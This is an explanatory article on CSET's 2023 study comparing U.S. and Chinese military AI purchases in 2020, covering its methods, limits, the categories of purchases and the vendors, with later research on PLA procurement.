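# CSET's 2023 comparison of U.S. and Chinese military AI purchases

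## What did the study compare, and how were the contracts found?

*U.S. and Chinese Military AI Purchases* is a short study comparing artificial intelligence (AI) purchases by the U.S. and Chinese armed forces during eight months of 2020. Margarita Konaev, Ryan Fedasiuk, Jack Corrigan, Ellen Lu, Alex Stephenson, Helen Toner and Rebecca Gelles wrote it. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published it in August 2023 and updated it on 5 September. CSET, founded in January 2019, is a research organization at Georgetown University's Walsh School of Foreign Service. It studies how AI, advanced computing and biotechnology affect security.

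CSET's 2023 study examined what AI the U.S. and Chinese militaries were buying, and compared the two where its researchers thought a comparison appropriate. They drew 300 U.S. contracts and 119 Chinese ones from procurement records that the U.S. Department of Defense (DOD) and China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), published between April and November 2020. The contracts covered equipment, services, and research and development. The study's main finding was that the two militaries gave similar attention to a similar set of uses, especially autonomous vehicles and intelligence gathering.

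### Why look at purchases?

Most analyses of military AI focus on what states hope to do one day, as CSET noted when it introduced an earlier study of the PLA, *Harnessed Lightning*. The problem is worse for China, whose military talks openly about wanting AI but reveals little about its actual technical capabilities. Studying purchases partly avoids this problem. In *Harnessed Lightning*, Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021) reasoned that a military willing to spend limited resources on a product clearly considers it useful.

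Different kinds of procurement records support different conclusions. A request for proposal (RFP) is a public call for suppliers to offer a product. It is evidence of what a buyer wants, including things that no supplier can yet make. An award notice names the supplier that won a contract, so it is evidence of a purchase. The 2021 report describes an award as something the PLA "sought to acquire and ostensibly received". The notice does not show that the product arrived, that it worked, or that any unit learned to use it.

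CSET has since studied both requests and awards. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, read thousands of PLA requests from 2023 and 2024 to learn about the military's priorities and ambitions. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, used award notices. The 2023 brief is also a study of awards, since it counts contracts and the vendors that won them. Some of those contracts paid for research, so a "purchase" in the brief may be a study or a prototype rather than a finished machine.

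China's military AI purchases serve a declared program. Chinese doctrine divides the PLA's modernization into three phases. Mechanization gave the troops modern vehicles and platforms, and informatization connected them with information technology. The third phase is intelligentization, which CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* defines broadly as the use of AI and other advanced technologies for defense. The term first appeared in China's 2015 defense white paper, according to Fedasiuk and colleagues, and PLA writers use it for a style of war in which networked machines fight people or other machines. The phases overlap, so some units fly drones and share targeting data while others are still replacing towed artillery with self-propelled guns. The vocabulary matters for anyone searching the records, because the Chinese word for "intelligent" appears on many kinds of products, and suppliers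 and purchasing offices have an incentive to use it broadly.

### The seven categories

Konaev and colleagues sorted contracts into seven areas that analysts commonly regard as priorities for military AI. The 2021 report uses the same seven headings, and the examples in the table come from the Chinese contracts that Fedasiuk and colleagues describe there.

| Category | What it covers | A Chinese purchase from 2020 |
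| --- | --- | --- |
| Intelligent and autonomous vehicles | Aircraft, boats, submersibles, ground vehicles and satellites that can steer or coordinate themselves to some degree | An autonomous tanker truck for the Ground Force |
| Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) | Collecting and interpreting information about an adversary or an area | A system for processing text in several languages |
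| Predictive maintenance and logistics | Forecasting breakdowns and managing supplies | A system that predicts equipment failures |
| Information and electronic warfare | Shaping or monitoring opinion, attacking and defending networks, jamming radar and radio | Software that groups public opinion on the internet into clusters |
| Simulation and training | War games, flight simulators and similar tools | A drone simulation and training center, for $630,000 |
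| Command and control (C2) | The process by which commanders direct forces, and the systems that serve it | Decision-making software for battalion and company commanders |
| Automatic target recognition (ATR) | Detecting and identifying possible targets in sensor data | A deep-learning system for spotting targets at sea |

CSET says its list of seven categories is far from exhaustive and that a significant number of records did not fit neatly into any of them.

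The team behind the 2021 report chose its seven categories after reading through its Chinese contracts, merging some headings from older lists and adding others. If Konaev's team then used the same categories for the American records, it sorted U.S. purchases with a scheme designed for Chinese ones. That could hide a difference between the two militaries, since any distinctively American use of AI would tend to end up among the purchases that fit none of the main categories, but it would not create a false similarity. CSET's summary of the brief does not explain how Konaev's team chose its categories.

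### What CSET states about the 2023 method

CSET explains little else about its method in the summary. It gives the period, the two publishers of the records, the categories and the number of contracts. It does not name the database or website behind the U.S. records, list the search terms in either language, or explain how it decided whether a contract involved AI. At the end, CSET notes an update on 5 September 2023 but gives no reason for it.

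Because of these gaps, the two totals may not be comparable. If the researchers searched for "unmanned" in one set of records and only for "autonomous" in the other, the first search would include remote-controlled drones and the second would not. The counts would then differ even if both militaries were buying the same things. The totals of 300 and 119 therefore don't establish that the United States bought two and a half times as much AI as China.

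AI contracts are hard to find in American records because technologies such as AI cut across the industry codes that officials use to classify contracts, so no single code identifies them. CSET's *Tracking Industry in Government Contracts* describes a separate project, with the data company Govini, that covered the whole federal government. The project found 806 contracts that explicitly mentioned AI or machine learning, worth about $536 million since 2005. CSET thought this was probably too low, because an agency may buy an analytic service that includes machine learning, and the contract's title and description may never mention it. The 2023 brief used a different method, but any search of DOD contract descriptions would have the same problem.

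### From 66,207 records to 343 contracts

The 2021 report's method for finding Chinese contracts is much better documented, and it shows how many judgments go into counting "AI contracts". Fedasiuk and colleagues started with 66,207 procurement records from between 30 March and 1 December 2020. CSET has not made the source of these records public. CSET's *Raw Data Used in the Production of Harnessed Lightning* explains that the data behind the report was released without the passages that would have exposed the source.

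Most of the 66,207 records were not purchases. By the report's own breakdown, 29,242 were requirements, inquiries or calls for bids, which makes them evidence of demand. Another 21,086 announced contracts, and the authors treated 18,354 of these as public award notices with enough detail to study. (Their table of record types gives figures that add up to 18,573 public awards. They do not reconcile the two numbers, but a gap of about one percent changes little.)

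CSET next searched the names of the public contracts for 14 terms. Some were explicit, such as "artificial intelligence", "computer vision" and the English abbreviation "AI". Others were very broad: "algorithm", "automatic", "prediction", "robot", "learning" and "unmanned". CSET had begun with narrow phrases and widened the list to miss fewer contracts. The search returned 523 contracts.

Many of the keyword matches had nothing to do with AI. "Learning" matched military education as well as machine learning, and "automatic" and "robot" matched factory equipment. CSET reviewed the contract names and descriptions by hand and removed 180 contracts, about a third of the matches. That left 343, or 1.9 percent of the public awards.

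Reading the search results by hand can remove false matches but not recover contracts the search missed. If a unit bought an image-recognition system under a name that contained none of the 14 search terms, the system is not among the 343. So the procedure probably includes some products that are "intelligent" in name only and misses some AI that was not advertised as such. The study does not estimate the size of either error.

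### Borderline cases

The study's rules for inclusion were generous. A product counted as AI-related if it had a clear connection to AI. The study included off-the-shelf drones, intelligent weather monitoring and intelligent power distribution, but excluded wing parts, molds for making drones, "intelligent welding systems" and "automatic drilling equipment". The names alone don't make clear why intelligent power distribution passes the test and intelligent welding fails it.

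Two entries from the report's list of coded examples show how hard it can be to decide whether a contract is for AI. One is a notice for two research projects, including one on algorithms that use the principles of seismic wave imaging to calculate how deep a projectile penetrates. The word "algorithm" was enough for the search to find it. The authors then coded it as AI and filed it under autonomous vehicles, in a subgroup for munitions. The other is a contract to research and validate prediction methods for low-emission gas turbines. It also contains a search term, "prediction", but the authors rejected it. Both notices describe calculations about a physical process, and neither title mentions machine learning or autonomous vehicles. From the titles alone, another careful reader could have made the opposite decision on both, though the full text of the notices may have justified the authors'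 choices.

Another difficulty is that each contract received only one label. CSET put a simulator for cruise missiles and drones under simulation and training, and research on a drone that jams enemy signals under electronic warfare. Either could have gone under vehicles. This matters especially for the vehicle category because it is the largest in the Chinese data and the most loosely defined. Nearly all the vehicle contracts use the word "intelligent", and CSET acknowledges that the nature of this intelligence is unclear.

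To make the labels more robust, the authors checked them with Elicit, an AI research assistant that the laboratory Ought had built on OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Elicit proposed a label for each contract, using the human labels of some other contracts as examples. At first, its labels matched the authors' in 50 percent of cases. One author then reviewed the mismatches, changed some of the human labels and ran Elicit again, and the match rate rose to 62 percent. Where the labels still differed, the authors kept their own.

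I would be wrong to call this a strong check.

Elicit learned from the authors' own labels, so its labels were not an independent check, and part of the improvement came from the authors changing their labels after seeing Elicit's. A rule that put every contract under vehicles would have matched the final labels 35 percent of the time. The authors call the sorting subjective, and they report no rate of agreement between two human coders. GPT-3 was also a weak model by later standards, so some of the disagreement surely came from Elicit's errors. The exercise shows only that a gap of a few contracts between two categories means very little.

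### Why 119 and not 343?

The 2021 report and the 2023 brief both come from CSET, cover the same months and share an author, Ryan Fedasiuk, but the report has 343 Chinese contracts and the brief has 119. CSET does not explain the difference in its summary of the brief. The brief may have used a stricter definition of AI, counted only certain buyers or drawn on a different collection of records. The summary also does not show whether the 119 contracts are a selection from the 343. The 2021 report's rules therefore only illustrate the kind of choices such a count involves, and percentages from one dataset cannot be applied to the other.

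### Limits of the records

Secrecy is the most serious limit. The 2021 collection included 14,024 records marked confidential and 2,270 marked secret, for which the authors had little beyond a name. About one in eight award notices was not public. Other contracts presumably never entered the collection. The PLA also replaced parts of some public notices with strings of the letter X, and CSET says it does not know why.

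The small size of the contracts also suggests that the data are incomplete. Those with a stated price averaged about $240,000, and Fedasiuk and colleagues concluded that the PLA's equivalent of a major weapons program was probably classified or otherwise missing. A low count in a sensitive field such as command and control may therefore reflect secrecy as much as lack of interest, and CSET gives a similar warning about that category in the 2023 brief. Counting contracts also gives a $1,300 alarm system the same weight as a $3 million platform for managing drone data.

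Both sides define their terms loosely. DOD's AI strategy describes AI as machines performing "tasks that normally require human intelligence", which covers decades-old autopilots as well as modern deep learning. Chinese engineers often use the words for "unmanned" and "autonomous" interchangeably, so a contract for a drone may or may not be for one that flies itself.

The study also covers only eight months, a short window for observing organizations that plan purchases over years. Those months fell early in the COVID-19 pandemic, which disrupted supply chains and business operations. CSET warns that the findings may not hold for military AI procurement more broadly. It is impossible to tell from the records whether the pandemic delayed one kind of purchase, or one country's purchases, more than the other.

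Finally, the word "military" covers different buyers in the two countries. China's official procurement records treat the large state-owned arms makers as extensions of the PLA. When the China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation, which builds rockets and satellites, orders software from a small firm, the order appears as a PLA contract. An American arms maker that did the same would be a private company hiring a subcontractor, and its order would not ordinarily count as a DOD purchase. The effect is large in the 2021 data, where the PLA's five service branches awarded 188 of the 343 AI contracts, and state-owned companies, military academies and other bodies awarded the remaining 155. It is unclear from CSET's summary whether the 119 Chinese contracts in the 2023 brief include buyers of this kind.

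## What were the two militaries buying?

Both militaries signed more AI contracts for vehicles than for anything else, and intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance also ranked high. In the 2023 brief, CSET called their levels of attention "comparable" and found that neither appeared to have invested much in AI for command and control.

CSET's summary of the brief gives no share for any category, but two news stories give one for vehicles. Bajak's 2024 Associated Press story, *US-China competition to field military drone swarms could fuel global arms race*, reported that vehicles made up more than a third of known contracts in both countries. The Wall Street Journal, in a passage that the website OODA Loop reproduced, put the share at "around a third" and said it was the largest in both countries. The two descriptions agree if each share was slightly above 33 percent, which would be about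 100 of the 300 American contracts and 40 of the 119 Chinese ones.

"Comparable" therefore describes how each military divided its contracts among uses, not how many vehicles it bought or how much it spent on them.

### How close is "comparable"?

CSET's summary includes no margin of error, so this rough calculation is not CSET's. If the contracts were random samples of everything each military bought, and a third of each sample was for vehicles, the 95 percent margin of error on that share would be about 8 percentage points either way for the 119 Chinese contracts and about 5 for the 300 American ones. The usual formula is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share and *n* is the number of contracts in the sample.

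The margin of error for the difference between the two shares is about 10 percentage points, wider than for either share alone. If vehicles made up 38 percent of one military's AI contracts and 29 percent of the other's, samples of this size could still have shown equal shares. The data can rule out a large difference, such as half of one military's contracts and a fifth of the other's, but not a moderate one.

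A margin of error based on sample size would understate the uncertainty, because the brief covers only contracts that each military published and CSET's search found, not a random sample. If China hides its drone contracts more often than the United States does, the drone share reported for China is too low. Shares for small categories are even less reliable. A use with a 4 percent share would have only about five Chinese contracts in the brief, so three or four missing notices would change its apparent importance considerably.

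### The Chinese contracts in detail

The 2021 report gives a full breakdown of its Chinese contracts, though its figures cannot fill in the brief's missing shares.

| Category | Contracts | Share of 343 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intelligent and autonomous vehicles | 121 | 35% |
| ISR | 63 | 18% |
| Predictive maintenance and logistics | 38 | 11% |
| Information and electronic warfare | 29 | 8% |
| Simulation and training | 22 | 6% |
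| Command and control | 15 | 4% |
| Automatic target recognition | 14 | 4% |
| Other (the remainder) | 41 | 12% |

The top categories are in the same order as in the brief. More contracts fell outside the seven categories than into any one of them except vehicles and ISR.

Most of the vehicle contracts were for aircraft. The Shenyang Institute of Automation, a state research institute, won a contract to supply the Air Force with "intelligent self-flying machinery" and another for a collision avoidance system. Five contracts were for underwater vehicles. At least four concerned "intelligent satellites" that can adjust their own orbits or maneuver close to other objects in space, though one of these was for simulation software.

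Several PLA units and state aerospace institutes also bought parts for drone swarms, groups of drones that coordinate with one another. These included self-organizing communications systems, software for managing a group, and sensors to prevent collisions. In October 2020 the Ground Force placed a $900,000 order for "drone swarm targets". Fedasiuk and colleagues note that the contract does not make clear what an engagement with such a swarm would look like. The name suggests that the Ground Force may have wanted targets for its troops to practice shooting at. If so, the order was preparation for defending against swarms, even though it counts toward China's interest in them.

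The U.S. military was also buying swarm technology. Axios' *Pentagon stares down "drone swarm" threat* (2024) cited the brief's U.S. data, which showed that DOD had signed at least five deals that explicitly mentioned swarming. Five is a small share of 300 contracts, though a supplier can work on drone coordination without using the word "swarm".

Budget figures are some independent evidence that vehicles were prominent in U.S. purchases. According to the analyses that Fedasiuk and colleagues cite, DOD spent between $800 million and $1.3 billion on AI in 2020, and a further $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion on unmanned and autonomous systems. CSET's *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI*, a separate 2020 budget study, found that more than two-thirds of DOD's science and technology money for AI was also related to autonomy. Autonomy covers more than vehicles, so these figures do not confirm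 the one-third share, but they make it unlikely that the share is an accident of which contracts CSET found.

The Chinese ISR contracts were mostly for software that interprets data, and many dealt with satellite images and other remote sensing. In August 2020, for example, the Strategic Support Force, then the PLA's branch for space, cyber and electronic warfare, ordered a system from the software company Uxsino to analyze geographic information. The Navy gave an ocean mapping contract to Startest Marine, which sells sonar equipment for surveying the seabed. The Ground Force paid for two collections of documents on foreign military equipment. Fedasiuk and colleagues judged that these priorities resembled those of the U.S. intelligence community, but they compared Chinese purchases with American statements of intent. The 2023 brief is better evidence on this point because it compares what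 both militaries bought.

Many of the other contracts were for less glamorous work. Two of the larger maintenance contracts, at $800,000 each, were for automatic test equipment for satellites, which technicians cannot inspect in person. The Navy's Submarine Academy paid for work on filtering out interfering signals. The target recognition contracts went largely to universities and state institutes still at an early stage of research. One was for a database of typical targets at sea, which a developer would need before training recognition software.

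### Does "intelligent" mean autonomous?

A remotely piloted drone can carry an "intelligent" camera or data processor and still depend on a human pilot for all its steering. It is seldom clear from the Chinese records whether the vehicle itself is autonomous, so 121 is an upper limit on the number of contracts for autonomous vehicles in that collection, and the true number could be much lower.

Autonomy is also a matter of degree. Bajak describes a program run by the U.S. Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency in which one person directed up to 133 air and ground vehicles in an exercise. The commander chose from a fixed set of tactics, such as scouting the inside of a building, and could call a tactic off, while the vehicles worked out the steps. Contracts for these vehicles and for a drone that only holds its altitude could both fall under "intelligent and autonomous vehicles". So even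 if the two militaries devoted the same share of their contracts to vehicles, one might have been buying far more autonomy than the other.

### Why so few contracts for command?

Only 15 of the 343 contracts in the 2021 report concerned command and control, which is surprising because Chinese military writers expect AI to transform how commanders make decisions. Most of the 15 had uninformative names such as "smart management systems".

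Two contracts were clearer. The Ground Force hired 4Paradigm, a large Chinese AI company, to build a decision-making model for battalion and company commanders, along with software for teaming people with machines. A battalion typically has several hundred soldiers, so the model was for fairly junior officers. The other contract, from a state shipbuilder's design center, was for an "intelligent loss management system" to help commanding officers carry on with fewer people after casualties.

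Where Fedasiuk and colleagues had enough detail to judge, the products seemed designed to support human decisions rather than replace them. That fits the PLA's public position that AI can't replace commanders (Lim 2026, *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*).

The PLA may have been more interested than its 15 contracts indicate. CSET cautions that its data and approach may explain the low count in both countries, and Fedasiuk and colleagues think the PLA's most significant AI projects for command are probably secret.

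The PLA may have been buying decision software that the public contracts do not show. Armed forces are generally secretive, and several Chinese companies that do not appear in the 2021 data advertise AI for command and publicly name the PLA as a partner or client. DataExa, for example, offers a "knowledge map" of U.S. aircraft carrier groups and their supporting bases, and lists the Strategic Support Force among its customers. StarSee advertises a system that combines live battlefield information into one picture for different units. CSET could not confirm the sales, and companies have reasons to exaggerate their military business.

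The ranking is weak evidence of the PLA's priorities because a small number of secret contracts could change it. About 2,500 of the award notices in the 2021 collection were confidential or secret. If one percent of those were for AI in command and control, the count for that category would rise from 15 to 40, slightly more than the public count for maintenance and logistics. The one percent is hypothetical, and secret contracts would presumably add to other categories as well.

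The categories may also hide some of the interest in AI for military decisions. A commander deciding where to fire needs to know what is out there, which of those objects are targets, and what the options are. The 2021 scheme puts software for finding objects under ISR, software for identifying targets under target recognition, and only software for weighing options under command and control. Together the three categories have 92 contracts, or 27 percent of the total. Interest in AI for military decisions accounts for less than that, because not all of those products served commanders directly, but surely for more than 4 percent.

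### Later requests for decision support

Requests from later years give a very different impression. Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 AI-related RFPs that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Their account gives a prominent place to decision support systems, which help a commander understand a situation or choose a course of action. They explain that these systems matter especially to the PLA because it sees them as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps.

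Some requests were for software to monitor world news and predict how events would develop. Others were much closer to combat. One PLA buyer wanted a system to control more than 80 aircraft over distances of more than 200 miles. Another wanted fast, reliable communications so that units could share reconnaissance and coordinate supporting fire. The targeting requests mostly concerned finding, identifying and tracking objects, and few dealt with what happens after a strike.

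The two studies do not show that the PLA turned from vehicles to decision-making between 2020 and 2024. Probasco and colleagues set out to study command, intelligence and targeting, and largely left out requests for robots and autonomous vehicles, which they planned to cover separately. Decision support was therefore almost bound to be prominent in what remained. They also chose not to count requests by task, since many were vague or involved several tasks at once, so they give no percentage to compare with the 4 percent from 2020. And they treat as decision support much of what the 2021 report classified as ISR and target recognition.

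The requests also show what units wanted rather than what they bought, so the contrast with the awards would not prove a change in priorities. Most of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments and prototypes. A fairer test would sort awards from the later years into the seven categories used for 2020. McFaul and colleagues gathered 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024 that could be used for this test, but they mainly used them to study the suppliers.

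The later requests show that PLA units wanted AI for decision-making and were willing to say so publicly. That counts against reading the 15 contracts from 2020 as a sign of lasting indifference.

### Requests for language models

More recent requests name particular large language models, the kind of AI that can write, translate and answer questions. Some of the change since 2020 reflects what was available to buy. No PLA unit could have ordered a DeepSeek model in 2020, because the company did not yet exist.

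*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick, April 2026) describes several such requests. In August 2025 a PLA unit asked for a system using a DeepSeek model to translate, extract information, write documents, analyze flight paths and compare images. Another request was for a DeepSeek-based system to command a group of unmanned vehicles. It could count as either a vehicle or a command purchase, which shows how poorly the old categories fit newer products.

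Other researchers have found the same kind of demand. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, from October 2025, reports dozens of procurement documents within six months that called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. Reuters, in a story carried by the Taipei Times (2025), could not verify all of them. In November 2026, two U.S. House committees published further examples, which IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarizes. One was a search for servers that could run both DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models for a command system.

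McFaul and Bresnick conclude that the PLA "is deploying those models for military use cases". They may well be right, but the requests they quote show only that units wanted the models, not that anyone installed or relied on them. The House committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. But because these models are cheap and anyone can download them, a unit that wants one can probably get it much more easily than it could get a new drone.

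### Decision support in the U.S. military

The American case shows more clearly that few contracts need not mean little interest. The U.S. military uses the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines data from many sensors and helps staff identify and choose targets. Probasco and colleagues list it among the leading examples of military decision support, alongside Israeli and Ukrainian systems. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video. So DOD was paying for a predecessor of its best-known decision support system three years before the period CSET studied, yet the brief found little American investment in AI for command.

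These points are consistent. In 2020 an analyst would reasonably have classified software that searches drone video as ISR. A military may also buy one large system for many headquarters through a few contracts, while buying different experimental drones from dozens of small companies.

American records can also be uninformative. An appendix to *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) lists decision support projects from 2024 and 2025 that used language models or other generative AI. The author searched federal contract databases for them, but many contracts omitted technical details because of secrecy or commercial sensitivity. The author therefore had to add press reports and company statements, and still considered the list conservative.

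The number of contracts may be a poor guide to which uses of AI reach the troops first. In a paper on what slows the U.S. military's adoption of AI, the Carnegie Endowment finds that AI has a growing role in decision support and intelligence analysis, but expects wider adoption to be harder, especially in physical autonomous systems. Vehicles accounted for the most contracts in 2020. But an autonomous drone has to withstand weather, jamming and rough handling, while image-sorting software can run on computers a headquarters already has.

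## Who sold AI to the two militaries?

Both militaries bought AI from many suppliers, most of which won only one contract. CSET found that the 300 American contracts in its 2023 brief went to 249 vendors and the 119 Chinese contracts went to 102, an average of about 1.2 contracts per vendor in each country.

Only 36 of the American vendors won more than one contract. Of those, 28 won two and eight won three or more. The other 213 vendors won one each, which leaves 31 contracts, about a tenth of the total, for the top eight. China had only 17 more contracts than vendors, so at least 85 of its 102 vendors must have won exactly one.

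This spread is surprising because a few large companies dominate the arms industry in both countries. American defense suppliers have consolidated for decades, according to Axios' *Tech race spurs U.S. investment in new defense suppliers* (2024). In China, only state-owned enterprises could historically compete for most major weapons contracts.

AI contracts are different partly because many are for things a small team can make, such as a piece of software or a study. A company needs no shipyard to compete for them. Brookings' *Understanding artificial intelligence spending by the U.S. federal government* describes a similar pattern across all federal agencies: 307 vendors shared 474 AI contracts over five years, and 245 of the vendors had just one. Its explanation is that agencies were still experimenting. (The three vendors with more than five contracts were AI Solutions, AI Signal Research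 and AI Biosciences. The researchers searched contract descriptions for "AI", so they may have caught some contracts because of the supplier's name rather than the work.)

The PLA may also have sought out small suppliers. Probasco and colleagues noticed that its requests from 2023 and 2024 were surprisingly specific about sensitive capabilities, and they think the PLA was probably trying to reach commercial vendors outside the traditional arms industry.

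### Universities

Universities won about 17 of the Chinese contracts (14 percent) and 9 of the American ones (3 percent). This 11-point gap is probably not just chance, since its margin of error is between 6 and 7 points by the same rough method used for the vehicle shares.

Some of this difference may come from how each government pays for research. DOD funds much of its university research through grants, which a search for contracts would miss. But Chinese universities also have a more direct role in weapons work. Seven of them, the "Seven Sons of National Defense", answer to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and work closely with the PLA. Six of the eleven top suppliers that Fedasiuk and colleagues list for 2020 were universities, and four of those belonged to the Seven Sons.

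### What a count of contracts hides

Counting contracts can understate a vendor's share of the spending. Of the 806 federal AI contracts that CSET studied with Govini, the technology company ECS Federal had only four, but they were worth more than $78 million, about 15 percent of the total spending.

Counting contracts can also hide growth in a company's sales. In 2025 the U.S. Army merged 75 contracts with Palantir into one agreement worth up to $10 billion over ten years, according to *The Business of Military AI*, a Brennan Center for Justice report (Toh and Ayoub, 2026). Palantir's share of contracts would fall as a result, even if the Army bought more from the company than before.

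The vendor on a contract may not have made the technology. For example, any contractor can use Microsoft's Azure platform to do work for the U.S. government. In China, Beijing Zhongtian Yonghua won a contract in August 2020 to supply intelligent sensor equipment to a state aerospace group. A business directory describes the company mainly as a distributor of American and Japanese instruments.

The data also miss subcontractors, probably more of them on the American side, because only China's records treat orders placed by arms makers as military contracts. If the brief includes those orders, some companies on China's long list of vendors would be unlisted subcontractors in the United States. Secret programs are missing for both countries, and large established contractors seem more likely than new companies to have won that work.

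### Military-civil fusion

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of drawing civilian firms, universities and technology into military modernization. It grew out of an older policy, begun under Deng Xiaoping in 1978, that encouraged state arms makers to produce civilian goods. That policy was meant to help the economy and make the arms makers more efficient. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it a key part of his defense policy. The government also wants private firms to compete with the state arms makers. Chinese officials now use the term less often in public, but McFaul and colleagues see no change in the goals.

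The 2021 report gives the most detailed picture of the PLA's AI suppliers in 2020. Of its 343 contracts, 331 named a supplier, for a total of 273 suppliers. Private companies made up 61 percent of these suppliers (166), subsidiaries of state-owned enterprises about a quarter, and universities 9 percent. (The report's text describes the 61 percent as a share of contracts, but 166 is 61 percent of 273, and the report's chart treats it as a share of suppliers.) Of the private companies, 108 had been founded since 2010. Most had fewer than 50 employees.

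These companies were private but often not independent of the state. Fedasiuk and colleagues describe a typical one as founded by science and engineering graduates of elite universities. It has its headquarters in an innovation park run by a university or a local Communist Party commission, and it depends on contracts from police bureaus, PLA units and state arms makers.

It is harder to say how much of this is due to military-civil fusion. Fedasiuk's team concluded that the policy was improving the PLA's access to private technology. Four years later, McFaul's team was less sure, because China's civilian technology sector had grown enormously in the same years and might have produced many of these suppliers anyway. The United States had just as many vendors per contract without such a policy, so a long list of small suppliers is weak evidence that China's policy worked.

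However, the United States has its own ways of helping small firms. In *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) found that agencies had reserved about 34 percent of recent federal AI contracts for small businesses.

### Do the traditional suppliers still lead in China?

*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* is a good test of the 2020 finding because it covers far more contracts. McFaul and colleagues found 1,560 winning organizations in 2,857 award notices from 2023 and 2024. They researched in detail the 338 organizations that had won at least two contracts.

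Eleven of the fifteen organizations with the most contracts were traditional suppliers, either state-owned enterprises or research institutions with ties to the defense sector. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its institutes won 92 contracts, and China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned maker of military electronics, won 90. Among nontraditional vendors, meaning companies that report no state ownership, the speech-recognition firm iFlytek Digital won the most, with 20.

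Yet nontraditional vendors as a group won more contracts than state-owned enterprises or research institutions. The table covers only the 338 repeat winners, and its contract count for state-owned enterprises is an estimate based on the averages McFaul and colleagues report.

| Type of supplier | Suppliers | Contracts | Stated value | Average value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | about 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
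| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

Many of the suppliers were small, but traditional suppliers led by contract value. There were six times as many nontraditional vendors as state-owned enterprises in this group, but they won an average of about three contracts each, compared with about ten for the state-owned enterprises. The state-owned enterprises' contracts were also more than four times as large on average, which gave them 63 percent of the stated value.

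Some of the difference from the 2020 results comes from how the researchers counted vendors. McFaul's team credited a subsidiary's contracts to its parent company if the subsidiary named its parent, and CETC alone has hundreds of subsidiaries. Counting each subsidiary as a separate vendor gives more vendors and fewer repeat winners.

The size of the sample matters even more. CETC's 90 contracts were about 3 percent of the total, so a random sample of 119 contracts would include about four of them. Such a sample would contain roughly 105 vendors, by an estimate that is not CSET's. A supplier with *k* of the 2,857 contracts has a chance of about 1 − (1 − 119/2,857)ᵏ of appearing at least once, and the estimate is the sum of these chances for all the suppliers.

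The 2023 brief found 102 vendors. State-owned enterprises and defense-linked institutes led the market in 2023 and 2024, but if CSET had seen only 119 contracts from those years, the market would have looked as dispersed as it did in 2020. The brief's vendor count is therefore good evidence that the PLA bought AI from many organizations, but almost no evidence about whether a few of them dominated.

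The 2025 study's breakdown of vendors by type is also incomplete, because McFaul's team did not classify the more than 1,200 organizations that won just one contract. If most of them were small private firms, nontraditional vendors had a larger share of the market than the table shows.

The label "nontraditional" can also mislead. Sichuan Tengden, which sold the PLA's Rocket Force a combat drone called the TB-001, counts as a nontraditional vendor, but its founder had been a deputy chief engineer at a state-owned aircraft design institute, and two regional governments invested heavily in the company. The sale was still one of the first known cases of a company not owned by the state supplying the PLA with a complete weapon system.

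McFaul's team also found that nontraditional vendors won 61 percent of the contracts they bid on and state-owned enterprises won 63 percent, which suggests real competition. However, the notices list only the three most competitive bids, so many losing bids are missing, and companies presumably avoid bidding on contracts they expect to lose.

### Palantir and Anduril

Spending in the American market has also become more concentrated in a few large firms, though most vendors remain small. Denford and colleagues studied 1,743 federal AI contracts from September 2023 to March 2026, about three-quarters of them from DOD. They found that 87 percent of vendors had only one or two contracts, while a few large firms held much of the value. In *Federal AI Spending in 2026*, Dawson, Denford and Desouza name Palantir, MITRE, ECS Federal, Booz Allen Hamilton and SAIC as the leaders. Small firms had dominated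 in the first study of their series, which covered contracts up to January 2022. The 2023 brief therefore probably covered the American market at an early stage.

Toh and Ayoub tracked two of the newer companies in defense procurement data. Palantir's annual defense revenue grew from $15 million in 2011 to $903 million in 2025. Anduril, which makes drones and surveillance systems, went from $27 million in 2019 to $912 million in 2025. Not all of this money was for AI, but both companies build their main products around AI.

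Palantir and Anduril have not replaced the traditional arms makers. Lockheed Martin's revenue from defense contracts in 2025 was $76 billion, about 42 times that of the two companies combined. But they can beat larger companies for particular contracts. According to Axios, the Air Force in 2024 chose drone designs from Anduril and General Atomics over those from Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman. The drones will fly alongside crewed fighters.

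Toh and Ayoub worry that military AI will replace "one form of market concentration with another". Their best evidence is that some competitors depend on Palantir. Saildrone, which makes unmanned boats, and the drone company Shield AI both use Palantir's technology for key components. Palantir can therefore benefit when either wins a contract, even though a list of vendors would show three separate companies.

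The headline values of contracts can exaggerate this concentration. Palantir's agreement with the Army is worth up to $10 billion, but Toh and Ayoub report that the Army had committed only $71 million under it.

### Why export controls miss most suppliers

The United States restricts many sales to China by naming particular organizations. For example, the Commerce Department's Entity List limits what American companies can sell to listed foreign organizations. This approach works best when the PLA has a few large, well-known suppliers.

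In 2020 the PLA had hundreds of small AI suppliers. Only 22 of the 273 suppliers in the 2021 report, or 8 percent, faced specific restrictions from the U.S. Departments of Commerce, Treasury or Defense. The other 92 percent still could not freely pass American technology to the PLA, because the United States also has general restrictions on sales to known military users. But an American company selling to an unlisted Chinese firm with 30 employees may not know that the firm supplies the PLA.

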